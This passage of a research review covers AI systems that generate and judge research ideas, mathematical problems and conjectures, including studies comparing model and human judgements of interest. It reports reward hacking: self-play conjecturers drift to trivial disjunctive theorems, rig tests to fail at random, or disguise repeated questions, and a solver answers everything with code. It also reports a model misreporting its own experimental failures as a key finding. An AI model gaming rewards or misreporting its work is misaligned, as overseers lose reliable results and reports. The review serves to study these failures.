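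Yamada and colleagues also did some of the selecting themselves, picking out the most promising outputs at each stage. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, choosing ones that fitted the workshop's topic, had correct code and were properly formatted. One scored 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. They list "naive or underdeveloped ideas" among the system's common failures. These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and Yamada and colleagues found that the automated reviewer's scores rose steadily with newer models.

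Self-assigned interest scores are still in use. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares systems for generating research ideas, runs The AI Scientist with its original fields for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The system's scores for its own ideas do not decide how well it does in the comparison, because the paper converts the ideas to a common format of about 100 words and has a separate panel of three judges score them for originality, feasibility and clarity.

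### Referees, proofs and laboratory tests

Some systems from 2026 make it harder for an idea to pass. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), one set of language-model agents proposes mathematical conjectures, and another set referees them, deciding whether a strong researcher should spend substantial time on each one. A referee's instructions put the burden of proof on the conjecture and tell the referee to try hard to show that it is wrong, already contained in earlier work, too easy, or a variation on a known result that teaches people little. To call a conjecture new, the referee has to name the closest earlier results it found and explain how the conjecture goes beyond each one. It has a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps for this work.

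This is much better than asking a model to score its own idea out of 10. The referee must cite particular papers, so a person can check its claims. Two of its four grounds for rejection, falsehood and prior publication, are also matters of fact. But a language model still has to judge whether a conjecture would teach anyone much.

A proof can settle whether a conjecture is true, but not whether it is interesting. *Moonshine* (2026) describes an agent that develops its own conjectures and tests them by attempting proofs and looking for counterexamples. Starting from the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, the agent formulated and explored a related conjecture about a class of neural networks instead of trying to settle the original directly. Mathematicians might not care about the new conjecture even if it were proved.

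Laboratory experiments can come closer to testing an idea's worth. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes systems that help choose scientific problems as well as solve them, and describes one for drug discovery called GALILEO. Robots and people carry out its experiments, and the system revises its hypotheses and designs in response to the results. If a proposed drug has no effect on its target, an experiment can show this, however interesting a model rated the idea.

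*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) raises another objection, that current language-model agents explore at random. To count as curious, an agent would need to keep a model of the field it is investigating, choose actions by how much it expects them to improve that model, and retain what it learns. OMNI's learning-progress measure partly met these requirements by tracking whether practice was improving the agent. The AI Scientist has no equivalent measure. It retains an archive of ideas and notes on its experiments, but it favours experiments whose results look promising over those from which it would learn the most.

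Using a better model as the judge might improve the judgements, but it would not answer that objection. It is also unclear how good the current judgements are. Gangloff points out that OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and The AI Scientist all rely on a language model's judgement of what is interesting without comparing it with what people select.

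## Whether model judgements of interest match people's

Two studies have since compared models' judgements of interest with people's, which OMNI and The AI Scientist did not do. Both use mathematics, where a problem or theorem is short enough for people and models to judge the same thing. The models agree with people fairly well on average about material that people wrote, but much less well about material that a model wrote.

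### Ratings of competition problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person rated ten of 18 problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. The 18 consisted of eight problems from American school competitions, an altered version of each (for example, with bigger numbers or one fewer step), and two controls. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and the researchers excluded anyone who rated its interest above 90. Twelve language models from five families rated the same problems, usually 20 times each.

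The researchers averaged the ratings for each problem and calculated R², the squared correlation, to measure the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages account for. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 depending on the model. To see how much agreement was possible, they repeatedly split the human raters into two random halves and compared the halves, which gave 0.72. A model can exceed this figure because half a group gives a noisier average than the whole group. The best models therefore predicted the average rating about as well as a second group of people would have.

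That is a good result, but it comes from 18 problems. A model can reach part of the agreement just by telling a competition problem from a primary-school sum. The raters also weren't typical, since the invitation asked people to take part only if they found mathematics problems interesting.

The models' interest ratings also closely tracked their difficulty ratings. For each person, Mishra and colleagues calculated the R² between their interest and difficulty ratings, and the average was 0.47. For the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, it was 0.9 or more. Only two of the other models, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral 7B, were below 0.8. Noise may explain some of the gap, because each person rated a problem only once. But a system rewarded by one of these models could probably raise its score just by making its problems harder.

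The length of a model's reasoning has a similar weakness as a proxy for interest. The reasoning models wrote more about the school-competition problems they later rated as interesting, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that length could one day serve as such a proxy. But the models also wrote more about problems they rated as difficult, and the link with interest disappeared on harder problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

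### One taste or many

Two sets of ratings can have the same average but be spread very differently. If half of the raters love a problem and half are bored by it, a model that answers 50 every time gets the average right but doesn't match any rater's view. Mishra and colleagues therefore also compared whole sets of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set.

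| Raters compared with people | Distance in points (lower is closer) |
|---|---|
| Another random half of the people | 9.5 |
| Best pool of models (three Mistral models and o3) | 9.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 |
| o3 | 21.9 |

Most of the models failed to reproduce the variety of human opinion. The distance between model and human ratings also grows when a model rates everything too high or too low, so it doesn't measure variety alone. Mistral 7B, a small model and one of the oldest in the study, came closest to people, but chance may explain much of its success. When the researchers turned down the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, Mistral's distance rose from 12.4 to 19.0. A model that answers erratically can produce a human-looking spread of ratings without capturing why people differ.

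Pooling the ratings of several models brought them closer to people's. The researchers tried every combination of two or more of the 12 models, and the best pool matched people about as closely as one half of the people matched the other. With thousands of combinations, one will usually match well by chance, so they also chose pools using some of the problems and tested them on the rest. The distance from people's ratings stayed at about 9.1. The choice of models matters more than the number. GPT-5 and o3 together had a distance of 20.6, hardly better than either alone, and adding models to the best pool tended to make it worse, probably because models from the same family give similar ratings.

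A pool of model judges that matches the spread of people's opinions preserves some of their disagreement, though it does not necessarily rank problems better than its best member. A developer who instead uses one judge for millions of decisions applies the same taste to all of them, and may never select a problem that a minority of people would have loved.

The reasons behind the ratings differed too. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 Olympiad how important each of 11 factors, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result, was in making a problem interesting. For every factor, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". The researchers asked each model the same questions 50 times, and most models gave only one or two different answers for each factor. This comparison is a little unfair, because asking one model 50 times is more like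 questioning one person repeatedly than questioning 50 people. The contestants also rated particular problems, but most problems got only one or two ratings, too few to compare with the models'.

### Problems that models wrote

None of this tests a judge on the output of another model, which is what it would see during training. Mishra and colleagues ran a smaller study of model-written problems. They asked Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 for 30 interesting competition problems each. They threw out 12 invalid problems, all from Mistral 7B, and showed 24 of the rest to 30 new participants without saying where the problems came from. Each of the 24 got 15 ratings.

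People found many of the model-written problems interesting. The highest-rated problem, with an average of 82.6, was to count the four-digit numbers whose odd-placed digits have the same total as their even-placed ones. The three models' problems averaged between 59 and 63, with no significant difference between models. Mistral 7B had matched human ratings best in the first study and o3 worst, so being better at judging interest did not make a model better at writing interesting problems.

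The judges did far worse on these problems. The best of them, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of only 0.336 with people's ratings. This is an R² of about 0.11, compared with at least 0.48 for every model on the human-written problems. The p-value was 0.109, which means that a judge with no relation to human opinion would reach a correlation this strong, in either direction, about 11 per cent of the time. The chance that the best of several such judges would do so is higher still. Models that agreed more with people on the human-written problems if anything agreed less on these, but this relationship was not statistically significant.

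The result is imprecise because it is based on only 24 problems. By a standard calculation, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation is roughly −0.08 to 0.65. The top of this range would be respectable, but slightly below the weakest model's correlation of about 0.69 on the human-written set.

The drop has at least two possible explanations. Mishra and colleagues suggest that models write a different kind of problem. When a program placed problems with similar wording and content close together on a map, the model-written ones mostly fell in different regions from the human-written ones. The other explanation is that the second set was harder to rank because its problems were all fairly good, with no equivalent of "28 + 13". A model had written every problem to be interesting and the researchers had removed the broken ones, so average ratings ran only from about 43 to 83. The human averages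 were also noisier because 15 people rated each problem instead of about 30. The study can't separate these explanations, but a judge used in training would face both difficulties, because the candidates from a competent generator would be model-written and would all look reasonable.

### What mathematicians single out

Paid volunteers may not share the tastes of professional mathematicians. Gangloff studied choices that mathematicians had already made instead of asking for ratings. In Mathlib, the library of computer-checked mathematics, contributors list the main results of each file, curators link to theorems from lists such as a well-known list of a hundred famous theorems, and notes refer to some theorems by name, such as Fermat's little theorem. These three groups of theorems hardly overlap.

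Gangloff tried to predict these choices in two ways. The first used the weighted combination of features described earlier, such as proof length. The second used a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, which rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem on a scale from 0 to 9. The judge did not see the theorems' names and was not trained on the choices.

The measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that, of two theorems from the same subfield, a score ranks the one that mathematicians singled out above the one they did not. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect ranking gives 100 per cent.

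| Predictor | Main results of a file | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Judge, shown only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Features and judge together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The judge did well for a model with no training on the task. When Gangloff also showed it the proofs, it caught up with the features on main results and named theorems and overtook them on the curated lists. Combining the judge with the features worked better than using either alone, so they must pick up partly different things.

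Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on the lists to its knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. That knowledge is of limited use to a system that invents theorems, because a new theorem is not yet in the canon.

The judge was weaker on research papers. Gangloff took 20,144 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2010 and 2018 and counted a result as singled out if its authors stated it in the introduction. The judge's AUROC on these papers was 66.9 per cent. This is a harder test, since the other results in a paper are often important too, whereas in Mathlib a main result is compared with every minor lemma in its subfield. The judge did slightly better on 1,418 papers that came out after its release, so it was not simply remembering famous papers.

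Definitions were harder still for the judge, whose AUROC for the main definitions in Mathlib's files was 54.9 per cent, close to guessing. A definition's use in later work predicted the choices better, at 67.7 per cent, whereas for theorems later use added no predictive power beyond the features. A definition's importance seems to depend on how people later use it, and a judge has little evidence of that when the definition is new.

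### How much of the taste is shared

Mathematicians might disagree so much that no single judge could serve them all. To test this, Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three kinds of choice in Mathlib and compared it with weights fitted to each kind separately. The share of the signal that the common weights keep is

share = (AUROC with common weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

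For main results this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91 per cent. It is 98 per cent for named theorems and 99 per cent for curated lists. Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions, so algebraists and probabilists do not seem to want different things from a theorem, at least in the qualities these features measure.

Individual taste exists but is small. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, split each author's papers in half, and measured how the author's choices in each half departed from the common pattern. The departures in the two halves correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the same field. Allowing for an author's taste raised the AUROC on that author's other papers by less than one percentage point.

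The two studies measured different things, so this result need not conflict with the wide disagreement among the Olympiad contestants. The shares of 91 to 99 per cent leave out anything mathematicians value that the features cannot express. Groups of contributors and curators with a similar education also made most of the choices in Mathlib, and a group's choices hide disagreements among its members. Gangloff accepts that agreement within one culture does not make interest objective. An author's fame may also distort the labels, by making a theorem more likely to get a name than an equally good one by somebody obscure.

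### Close variants

The AUROC mostly measures how well a score separates important theorems from routine lemmas. A system that generates mathematics also has to choose between versions of the same theorem, and Gangloff tested this separately. For each of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, a language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases, weaker statements and routine generalisations. The task was to pick the original from these variants.

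With the most trivial variants removed, the features picked the original in 62 per cent of groups, compared with 45 per cent for the judge and 26 per cent for a random choice. But nearly all of the features' success came from measuring how well a statement followed from the text before it in the file. The contributors had written that text to lead up to the theorem they kept, so it indicated which statement was the original. A system choosing among new theorems would have no such text. Without this information, the features picked the original in 33 per cent of groups, compared with 21 per cent for a random choice.

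Even that small advantage did not carry over to new kinds of variant. When Gangloff left one kind out of the training data, the features did little better than chance on it, and they ranked special cases above the originals. Training had fitted them to the way a language model writes dull variants rather than to what makes the original better. The judge did better than chance but was wrong more often than right. Some of its errors may be excusable, because the contributors never had to choose between these versions and might have liked some of the generalisations.

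Neither study trained a system on a judge's ratings, so what follows about training is an inference. An optimiser searches among model-written outputs, and as it improves, many of these will be close variants of earlier high scorers. The studies found that judges agreed least with people under these two conditions. A judge that does well on a benchmark of human-written theorems may therefore do much worse as a source of reward.

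Suppose a generator writes 100 problems and a developer keeps the one that the judge rates highest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that problem will on average be about 2.5 × r standard deviations more interesting to people than a typical candidate, where r is the judge's correlation with people. With the best correlation on human-written problems, about 0.88, the gain is 2.2 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.336, it is 0.8. A weak judge is therefore still better than none, and may be enough for a developer who only wants to filter out obviously uninteresting problems. But this rough calculation assumes that the correlation holds among the highest-rated candidates. The correlation is more likely to fall, because training pushes a generator towards whatever the judge overrates.

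### Newer models and research work

The models in these studies are old by current standards. Mishra and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and Gangloff used models from 2024 as judges. Better models may be better judges, but there is some reason to doubt it. In Mishra and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and o3 matched the spread of human ratings less well than much weaker models did.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested newer models on its own work, which includes planning experiments and writing short research reports. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in the latest round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the leading models in the previous round did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis,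 but fell short on open-ended tasks that needed broader judgement, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. A system like The AI Scientist depends on this kind of judgement to decide which ideas to pursue.

These tests did not measure interest itself, and they were small. The previous round had 11 tasks, with one attempt at each and no human help. Still, telling an informative result from an uninformative one is close to what an interest score has to do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from that round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

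## Rewarding systems for inventing problems

A model that invents problems can get its interest score from another model's attempts to solve them, rather than from a judge of how interesting they are. In conjecturer-solver self-play, a conjecturer model invents problems and a solver model attempts them. Both often start as copies of the same language model. The conjecturer earns the most reward for hard problems that the solver sometimes gets right, and the solver earns reward for correct answers. Training updates both models after each round.

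The method could provide an endless supply of practice problems that people don't have to write. It could also help with very hard problems, on which ordinary reinforcement learning stalls because a solver that never succeeds earns no reward. Practising on easier, related problems might help the solver learn to solve the hard ones.

### Rewards for the right difficulty

Rewarding a conjecturer whenever the solver fails would favour impossible problems. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a way around this called PAIRED, for agents that learn in simulated environments. One model designs the environments, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try each one. The designer's reward is the regret:

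regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

If a maze has no exit, both agents score 0 and so does the designer. The designer also scores 0 if both agents find the exit easily. If the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.2, the designer scores the difference, 0.7, which is called the regret. The designer therefore does best with solvable mazes that the protagonist has not mastered. Once the protagonist learns these, the designer has to build harder ones. PAIRED's agents coped better with unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random environments or on ones built purely to defeat them.

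Most language-model systems drop the second agent and estimate difficulty from repeated attempts. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model invent and solve short programming puzzles, and checks the answers by running the code. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the conjecturer's reward is 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics questions and cannot check the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If p is the share of attempts that give this answer, the conjecturer's reward is 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|, before a deduction for repetition. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a cruder reward for coding problems, which is 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of the tests.

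With eight attempts at each problem, the first two rewards would be:

| Share of attempts counted as correct | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur, since some answer is always the most common |
| 1/8 | 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 | 1 − 2 × 3/8 = 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the conjecturer the highest average reward, 0.65, for problems with a true success rate of about 0.26. Harder problems can earn more if the solver succeeds at least once, but they earn less on average because the solver is more likely to fail all eight attempts, which leaves the conjecturer with no reward. If the solver's true success rate is 1/8, this happens 34 per cent of the time and the average reward is 0.53. For a true success rate of q, the average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸.

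Unlike learning progress, these rewards measure how hard a problem is now, not whether practice helps. Zhao and colleagues intend theirs to capture how much the model will improve by training on a task, but they calculate it only from the current success rate. A question asking for the results of three coin tosses would always have a success rate of 1/8, so it would keep earning a high reward. R-Zero's version also gives an ambiguous question the full reward if half of the solver's attempts happen to agree on one reading of it. Huang and colleagues discard questions with very low agreement before training the solver, partly to remove ambiguous ones, but a question on which half the attempts agree passes this filter.

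Even so, the rewards work well for a while. Absolute Zero's model did better on average across coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples. Three rounds of R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1.

### Hard problems that teach nothing

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes SSR, a system in which one model plays two roles: a conjecturer that puts bugs into real software and a solver that learns to repair them. The paper argues that a capable enough conjecturer could indefinitely hold the solver at the success rate that earns the conjecturer the most reward, while teaching the solver nothing useful. If the conjecturer writes the tests that decide whether a repair worked, it can write one that passes at random a fifth of the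 time. If the developers ban randomness, the test can calculate a pseudo-random number from the text of the repair. If they don't let the conjecturer write the tests, it can hide the random failure in the software and scramble the code so that the solver can't find it.

A conjecturer with less freedom could still specialise in one kind of problem with adjustable difficulty, which the paper calls tunnel vision. In its example, long multiplication, the conjecturer adds digits as the solver improves, which keeps the success rate constant. Joining problems together has the same effect. If the solver has an even chance of solving each of three unrelated problems, requiring it to solve all three lowers its success rate to 1/8 without introducing any new skill.

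These are thought experiments, and in practice SSR did well, repairing more bugs on two standard tests than a model trained on human-written bug descriptions. But rewarding the conjecturer for difficulty gave almost the same results as rewarding it for any valid bug, possibly because a single number from eight attempts gives little information about what made a bug hard. A conjecturer that can barely learn from its reward is also unlikely to exploit it, so SSR's fairly short training run may be weak evidence of what would happen in longer ones.

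Zhao and colleagues found a simple shortcut. When they asked their model to build harder programs out of earlier ones, it often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result, so the new puzzle was no harder. Some other apparent shortcuts were harmless or even helpful. Certain puzzles contained comments or variables that gave away part of the answer, and performance fell when the researchers removed them.

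### A third model to judge the problems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for long enough to watch a conjecturer's problems deteriorate. Their aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. The theorems were written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote Lean proofs, and used copies of it as the solver, the conjecturer and a judge called the Guide. Each round has four steps:

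1. For every target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the conjecturer writes a related but simpler theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each invented theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each invented theorem for its relevance to the target and its clarity.
4. Training updates the solver using its correct proofs of the harder theorems, and the conjecturer using its reward.

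The conjecturer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. The difficulty score is 1 − s, but drops to 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in that round. The Guide rates relevance (r) from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion (c) from 0 to 4, and redundant assumptions (u) as 0 or 1. Its score is

G = r + (2 − c) + (1 − u)

or 0 if c is 3 or 4.

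Suppose the solver proves an invented theorem in one attempt out of eight, so the difficulty score is 7/8. If the theorem is directly useful for the target (r = 4) and has a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions, G is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the reward is about 6.1. An equally useful theorem with a complicated conclusion earns nothing. A theorem with a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions that is unrelated to the target (r = 1) still earns 7/8 × 4 = 3.5, so a complicated conclusion lowers the reward more than irrelevance does.

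The full system eventually proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did in four attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone never solved 1,346 of them. The full system solved almost 10 per cent of these, although it had about twice as many attempts.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the conjecturer drifted towards theorems with long conclusions full of "or" clauses. Fewer than 10 per cent of the targets have such conclusions, but the share among the invented theorems rose to more than 80 per cent according to a caption in the paper, and nearly 100 per cent according to its text. The conclusions also became almost ten times as long as those of the targets. A statement such as "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so adding parts is probably an easy way to make a theorem harder to prove without making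 it false.

Without the Guide, the conjecturer produced far more problems that the solver could learn from by the usual measure, yet the solver proved slightly fewer targets. Curves fitted to each run's progress level off at 67.1 per cent of targets with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The first figure varies by about 1.1 per cent when the researchers refit the curve to random halves of the data, and that does not include variation between repeated training runs. The system with the Guide was ahead throughout training, which is better evidence for the Guide. Without it, the problems deteriorated much more obviously than the solver's results did.

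The Guide's success also depended heavily on people. Bailey and colleagues developed its instructions by repeatedly reading the invented problems during a long test run, identifying flaws and telling the Guide to mark them down. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can apply such a checklist, but not that it would have spotted the flaws unaided. The invented theorems stayed about as short and simple as the targets for the rest of training, but the Guide's instructions mention length and simplicity, and a different kind of drift could have been harder to notice. The researchers expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, and suggest training it to favour problems that soon lead to the solver proving the target.

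### The value of a target

Removing the link to unsolved targets did far more harm than removing the Guide. In this version, the conjecturer received no targets, only a fixed prompt to produce an "interesting and mathematically meaningful" theorem from any area of mathematics. It invented many theorems that were difficult for the solver, but the solver proved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

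This version also lacked the Guide, so it should be compared with the system that kept the targets and lost only the Guide. That system still clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning, which means that most of the benefit of self-play came from having the conjecturer work towards particular theorems. Asking for interesting mathematics instead did not provide the same benefit. However, the researchers counted only proofs of the targets, so the solver may have learned other mathematics that they did not measure.

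An obvious way to prevent a conjecturer from drifting is not to train it. Bailey and colleagues also tested this frozen conjecturer, which did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than a conjecturer trained without a Guide, even though the trained one gamed its reward. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen conjecturer produced, and because the conjecturer could not adapt, the supply of useful practice dwindled.

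The solver can also disrupt the conjecturer's training. Under one common training method, the solver's answers quickly became almost identical across attempts, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it had hardly any reward to learn from. Self-play then did no better than using the same training method on the targets alone.

### Repetition in disguise

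R-Zero's early gains did not last. Huang and colleagues saw performance decline after several rounds in models of every size they tested, and smaller models declined sooner. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) continued the 4-billion-parameter model's training to a fifth round, and its average on mathematics tests fell from 49.1 to 42.9, almost exactly where it had begun. An 8-billion-parameter model's average fell less, from a peak of about 54.7 to 53.1.

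Li and colleagues blame hidden repetition. R-Zero reduces a question's reward if its wording resembles that of other questions in the same batch. This penalty helps somewhat: removing it lowered the average by about three points in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But the conjecturer can avoid it by reusing questions from earlier rounds or by putting the same calculation into a new story. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can need the same reasoning as one about cars and wheels. The penalty fell during training even though the share of questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71 to 84 per cent.

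Their remedy has two parts. First, a language model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, with generic variables in place of the chickens and rabbits, and the system compares the programs instead of the wording. Second, the system keeps a memory of earlier rounds and penalises new questions that resemble the old ones, individually or on average. With both parts, the smaller model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the program comparison.

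Zhao and colleagues had tried rewarding variety in Absolute Zero and seen no significant benefit. One of their measures counted the edits needed to turn one program into another, which can make two versions of the same idea look very different. Li and colleagues' measure is better, but GPT-4o still classified 53 per cent of the final round's questions as duplicates. It also requires problems that a program can solve, so it would be hard to use for essay questions or research ideas.

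### How far a set of theorems reaches

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) point to the same drift in two earlier theorem-proving systems. STP needed filters to remove inelegant conjectures, and Minimo's conjectures became longer without becoming deeper. Chen and Li study mathematically why rewarding a system for the number of theorems it can prove would allow this.

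They picture all theorems as points in a network. A link joins two theorems if any solver of the kind being studied would have nearly the same chance of proving each. The basic conjecturer starts from a known theorem and moves to a random neighbour. Chen and Li assume that the network is well connected, in the sense that for some fixed number κ and every finite set of theorems A,

κ × (number of links leading out of A) ≥ total number of links at each theorem in A, added up

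If κ is 10 and the theorems in A have 1,000 links between them by this count, at least 100 links must lead to theorems outside A. The solver therefore always has new theorems within reach. Under further assumptions about how well the solver generalises from its training, Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

A system could achieve exponential growth by posing ever longer arithmetic problems, so such growth is not impressive in itself. Chen and Li therefore propose counting every theorem within τ steps of one that the solver can already prove, where τ is a number the developer chooses. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, but one solver's theorems are all in one region of the network and the other's are spread over two, the second solver has more theorems within τ steps.

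To encourage this kind of spread, they define a diversity score for the theorems that a conjecturer produces. Pick one of these theorems at random, take τ random steps through the network, and let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x. Then

diversity = 1 / (sum over all x of q(x)² / π(x))

where π(x) is a weight that reflects how well connected x is. If every weight were 1 and the walk were equally likely to end at any of 10 theorems, the diversity would be 1 / (10 × 0.1²) = 10. With 100 equally likely theorems it would be 100. The improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbours so as to make this score as high as possible, and Chen and Li show how a model could learn the similarities between theorems that the calculation requires.

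They have not trained a system this way, so how much the method would help is unknown. It should discourage tunnel vision, because a thousand multiplications in one part of the network would add little to the score. But the links reflect which theorems solvers find similarly hard, not which ones matter to mathematicians, so a conjecturer could score well with trivial theorems from many regions.

### Reward hacking without an audience

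In some systems the solver games the reward. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model act as both the conjecturer, which wrote instructions, and the solver, which followed them. A reward model scored the responses, and the conjecturer's reward rose when the solver scored badly. In some runs the exchange eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, for example, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, whether or not that helped.

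Kuba and colleagues added a second score, which the original version of the model gave for the clarity of each instruction and the helpfulness of each response. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. In their main experiment, though, the extra score raised the trained model's win rate only from 40.1 to 40.6 per cent. That experiment used a different reward model from the one that had favoured Python, so it does not measure how much the extra score helps when a run is degenerating.

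A reliable checker prevents the solver from earning reward for wrong answers. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) used one, training a model on programs with formal proofs of correctness, but still found that the conjecturer had to propose varied problems of suitable difficulty. Bailey and colleagues' Lean checker was just as strict, and it accepted proofs of the theorems full of "or" clauses because the proofs were correct.

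Rewarding usefulness more directly can create new shortcuts. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the conjecturer according to whether training on its problem would push the solver in the same direction as training on a reference task. In the Lean version, the reference tasks were proofs the solver had already found, which the conjecturer received as examples and learned to copy. Giving more weight to novel problems reduced the copying, and the system then proved as many theorems as one rewarded for difficulty, using 40 per cent less computing time.

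The conjecturers in these experiments hacked their rewards much as EURISKO's heuristic H59 did, although they had no human audience to flatter, alarm or keep online.

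## Training research ideas on citations and expert excitement

Research ideas can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs, and carrying one out can take months. Some developers have therefore turned to records of what scientists have found interesting, especially citation counts. Their systems use a model of scientists' interest to directly reward another model for the ideas it writes, whereas OMNI used its judge only to select which tasks an agent practised.

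### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive after publication. They define a model as having scientific taste if it can judge which of two papers will have more impact and can propose high-impact ideas. By these definitions, a widely cited paper has high impact even if its main result is false, and an important paper that nobody cites has none.

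The researchers formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted to arXiv up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had clearly more citations. Without this matching, a judge could do well by choosing the older paper, or the one from a field where citations are more common.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train language models as judges. The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In one example, the judge correctly chose a paper about an algorithm for training language models over one about generating training data, partly because it predicted that the algorithm would stay relevant for longer.

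In the tests, each judge saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and a pair counted as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and always naming the first paper would score zero. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.7 per cent after training, up from 69.7 per cent before. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent without special training. On papers from 2025, which came out after the training data ended, the trained judge scored 83.1 per cent.

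The judge is not given author names, and training still improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers had links to the same computer scientist or covered very similar topics. Author fame therefore does not explain the result. The judge has evidently learned something about the papers' content, or at least about how their abstracts describe it.

It is harder to say whether the judge has learned to recognise good science. It picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3 per cent of pairs, and the paper with better peer-review scores at a leading machine-learning conference in 88.5 per cent. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that it has learned patterns of scientific value that carry over from one measure to another. They may be right, since good papers may attract citations, online attention and praise from reviewers. But papers could also attract all three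 because their abstracts claim broad and surprising results, and these tests cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Rewarding a generator for winning

The researchers next used a judge as the reward model for a second language model, which writes the ideas. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up studies, each with its own title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other one, as in a round-robin tournament. If there are G ideas, the reward for each is

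reward = number of comparisons won / (G − 1)

With five ideas, for example, one that beats three of the other four gets a reward of 0.75. The average reward is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. Five poor ideas therefore receive as much in total as five good ones. Because the reward depends only on how the judge ranks the ideas against each other, it pushes the generator towards whatever the judge favours without setting a minimum standard.

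After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two generators beat its untrained version in 81.5 per cent of comparisons on new papers from the same months, and in 83.0 per cent on papers from later months. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided the winners by majority vote. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas, and no people rated them in this comparison. The result shows that training on one model's verdicts produced ideas that three other models also rated more highly. Mishra and colleagues found with mathematics problems that judges that do well on human-written material can do much worse on material from models, so agreement among several models is limited reassurance.

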